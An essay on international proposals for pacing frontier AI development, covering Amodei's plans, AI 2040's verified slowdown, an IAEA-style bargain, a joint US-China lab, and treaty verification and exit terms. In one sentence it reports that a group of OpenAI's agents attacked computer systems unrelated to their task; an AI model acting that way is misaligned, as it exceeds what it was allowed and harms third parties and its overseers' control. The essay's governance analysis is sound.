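In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers are asking for preparation and not for a slowdown now. Starting this work requires little cooperation between states, because American and Chinese engineers could begin separately. Later they would have to examine each other's devices for hidden weaknesses.

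The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same view among the companies' leaders. The US government can already stop its own companies, at least briefly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

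Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a fuller plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Under the plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

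Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and the American lead is only seven or eight months. At least four or five months would have to come from Chinese restraint or a longer lead. (Chinese companies learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them a little as well.)

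In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause and calls for safety talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls. He also outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

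Most of this plan can start without China's consent, which is its great advantage when relations are bad. The later steps are harder because China would have to accept limits from a country that still withheld its best chips. Bauschard adds that China might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting while it still could. This is the commitment problem again, and evaluators inside American companies would not solve it.

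### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries improve their AI slowly. In the scenario, AI grows quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers pause once their models are as able as human geniuses and use the time for alignment research. They then deploy millions of these models.

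Rodriguez and Cox explain that under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and could check what the others were doing. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more. These costs are a minor obstacle for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

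The plan's goal is to track 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million untracked. If one government held all of those and each did the work of an H100, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months. The untracked chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide. Still, the percentage alone is weak evidence of whether one side could cheat.

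Supporters reply that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is a good answer while the open projects are improving, but a weaker one during the pause, when a secret project only has to keep going. It could also start from the research that the plan makes public. Inspectors would therefore need to be most effective in the mid-2030s, when hidden sites may be smaller than they are now.

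Plan A requires far more cooperation between states than Amodei's first steps do. Each side would admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable data centers and keep its newest computers where the other could reach them. Rivals could accept this without liking each other, but they would have to negotiate for years without a crisis ending the talks.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building bombs. Much of this help comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. In their model, two states do research over many periods, and luck affects how fast they progress. Some discoveries have side effects that harm both states. The first state to reach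 a major milestone wins a prize, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology.

Their main result is that when the prize for coming first is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a laggard who is almost level would rather try to win, while one who is far behind cannot threaten the leader. But if ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a leader can also persuade a laggard who is far behind to stay out of the race.

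The leader can't simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Suppose racing costs the laggard 10 and gives it a 30 percent chance of a prize worth 100, for an expected gain of 20. The leader instead offers it 5 a year to stay out. After two years without research, the laggard's chance has fallen to 10 percent and racing is worth nothing to it, so the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee that it would receive only 10 in total, so it refuses the offer. Sharing knowledge would keep the laggard's chance near 30 percent. The laggard could then rejoin the race at any time, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal.

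Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can work when neither side can observe the other perfectly. One reason to expect it to work in practice is that a leader who hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it.

The result suggests a problem with Amodei's plan. Export controls may give the United States more to bargain with, but if they widen the gap too far, the United States may see no need to bargain. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so we can't tell whether an eight-month lead is within the workable range. AI is also harder to share safely than nuclear power. Critics think help with civilian nuclear power has spread weapons technology, even though a reactor and a bomb are different machines. With AI, the same training methods can produce both a medical assistant and a hacking tool.

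### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to have the most advanced AI at the same time. They prefer this to disarmament, which they think would sacrifice too many civilian benefits. Because one country can give another a copy of an AI model at almost no cost, the leading country could end the race by sharing its model. However, it might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

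They propose merging a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would split the computing power for running it roughly equally, because a country with the best model but few chips would still be vulnerable to its rival.

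This design would require the friendliest relations of any here. It would reverse the American chip controls, and it would reassure each government only while nobody else had a better laboratory. Google or a secret military project might pull ahead, so governments would still need to search for hidden sites. The proposal is most useful for showing how much a race depends on unequal access. Two states with the same model and the same number of chips would have much less to fear from each other, although both could still lose control of the model.

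### Who holds the power, and who gives up the lead

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect whichever company is ahead. The best reply is to put the limits into law and have outsiders enforce them. Amodei's second essay moves in that direction. International designs raise the same worry on a larger scale, because whoever ran the joint laboratory would control the most powerful technology in the world. Plan A avoids a single global authority, but officials would still have to judge whether an odd reading from a data center was an accounting error or a secret project.

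Others object that an agreement would give away the American lead. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make it attractive to China and unacceptable in Washington. If an agreement preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment, and better inspections can't resolve that disagreement over who should be ahead.

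Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept part of this objection. They write that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it in second place permanently, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If throttling meant further chip restrictions, China could respond by restricting rare earths, and the threat might end the trade truce without producing an agreement.

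Friedman's dilemma would be less severe if both governments came to fear the technology more than they fear each other, or if the Americans could be sure that China was slowing down too. The United States could then give up part of its lead with less risk that China would use the time to overtake it.

### Surviving a breakdown

Some checks would continue even if the two governments stopped speaking. Other countries can watch by satellite and examine sales records held in Taiwan or the Netherlands without the permission of the country being checked. Inspectors and cameras inside data centers provide better evidence, but a government can expel the inspectors and unplug the cameras. An agreement that has to outlast a crisis should therefore include a limit high enough that outsiders can check compliance without the government's help, even if it also sets a stricter limit for when relations are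 good.

Governments could also begin with steps that require little of them, such as a chip register, and add limits once they had seen that the checks worked. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how governments might later relax the limits. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. Governments would then raise the limit on computing power in stages.

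A country could still leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might prevent members from responding in time. But a short notice period gives the remaining members little time to prepare if the country that leaves is their main rival.

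Finke assumes that damage to a country's reputation would be the main penalty for cheating. Governments on bad terms may not care about that, and they would dispute every accusation. An automatic penalty would avoid some of the argument. In one design Finke mentions, each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop their development by withholding it. Chips could also be designed to need a new license every few weeks to keep running. If relations collapsed and officials stopped issuing licenses, both sides' chips would stop, whereas the collapse of an ordinary treaty would leave both free to race.

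The same feature could be dangerous, because during a crisis over Taiwan either government might withhold its key to hurt the other, even if nobody had cheated. If banks and hospitals ran on the same chips, withholding a key would look like an attack. Governments could reduce the danger by applying the keys only to the largest training sites.
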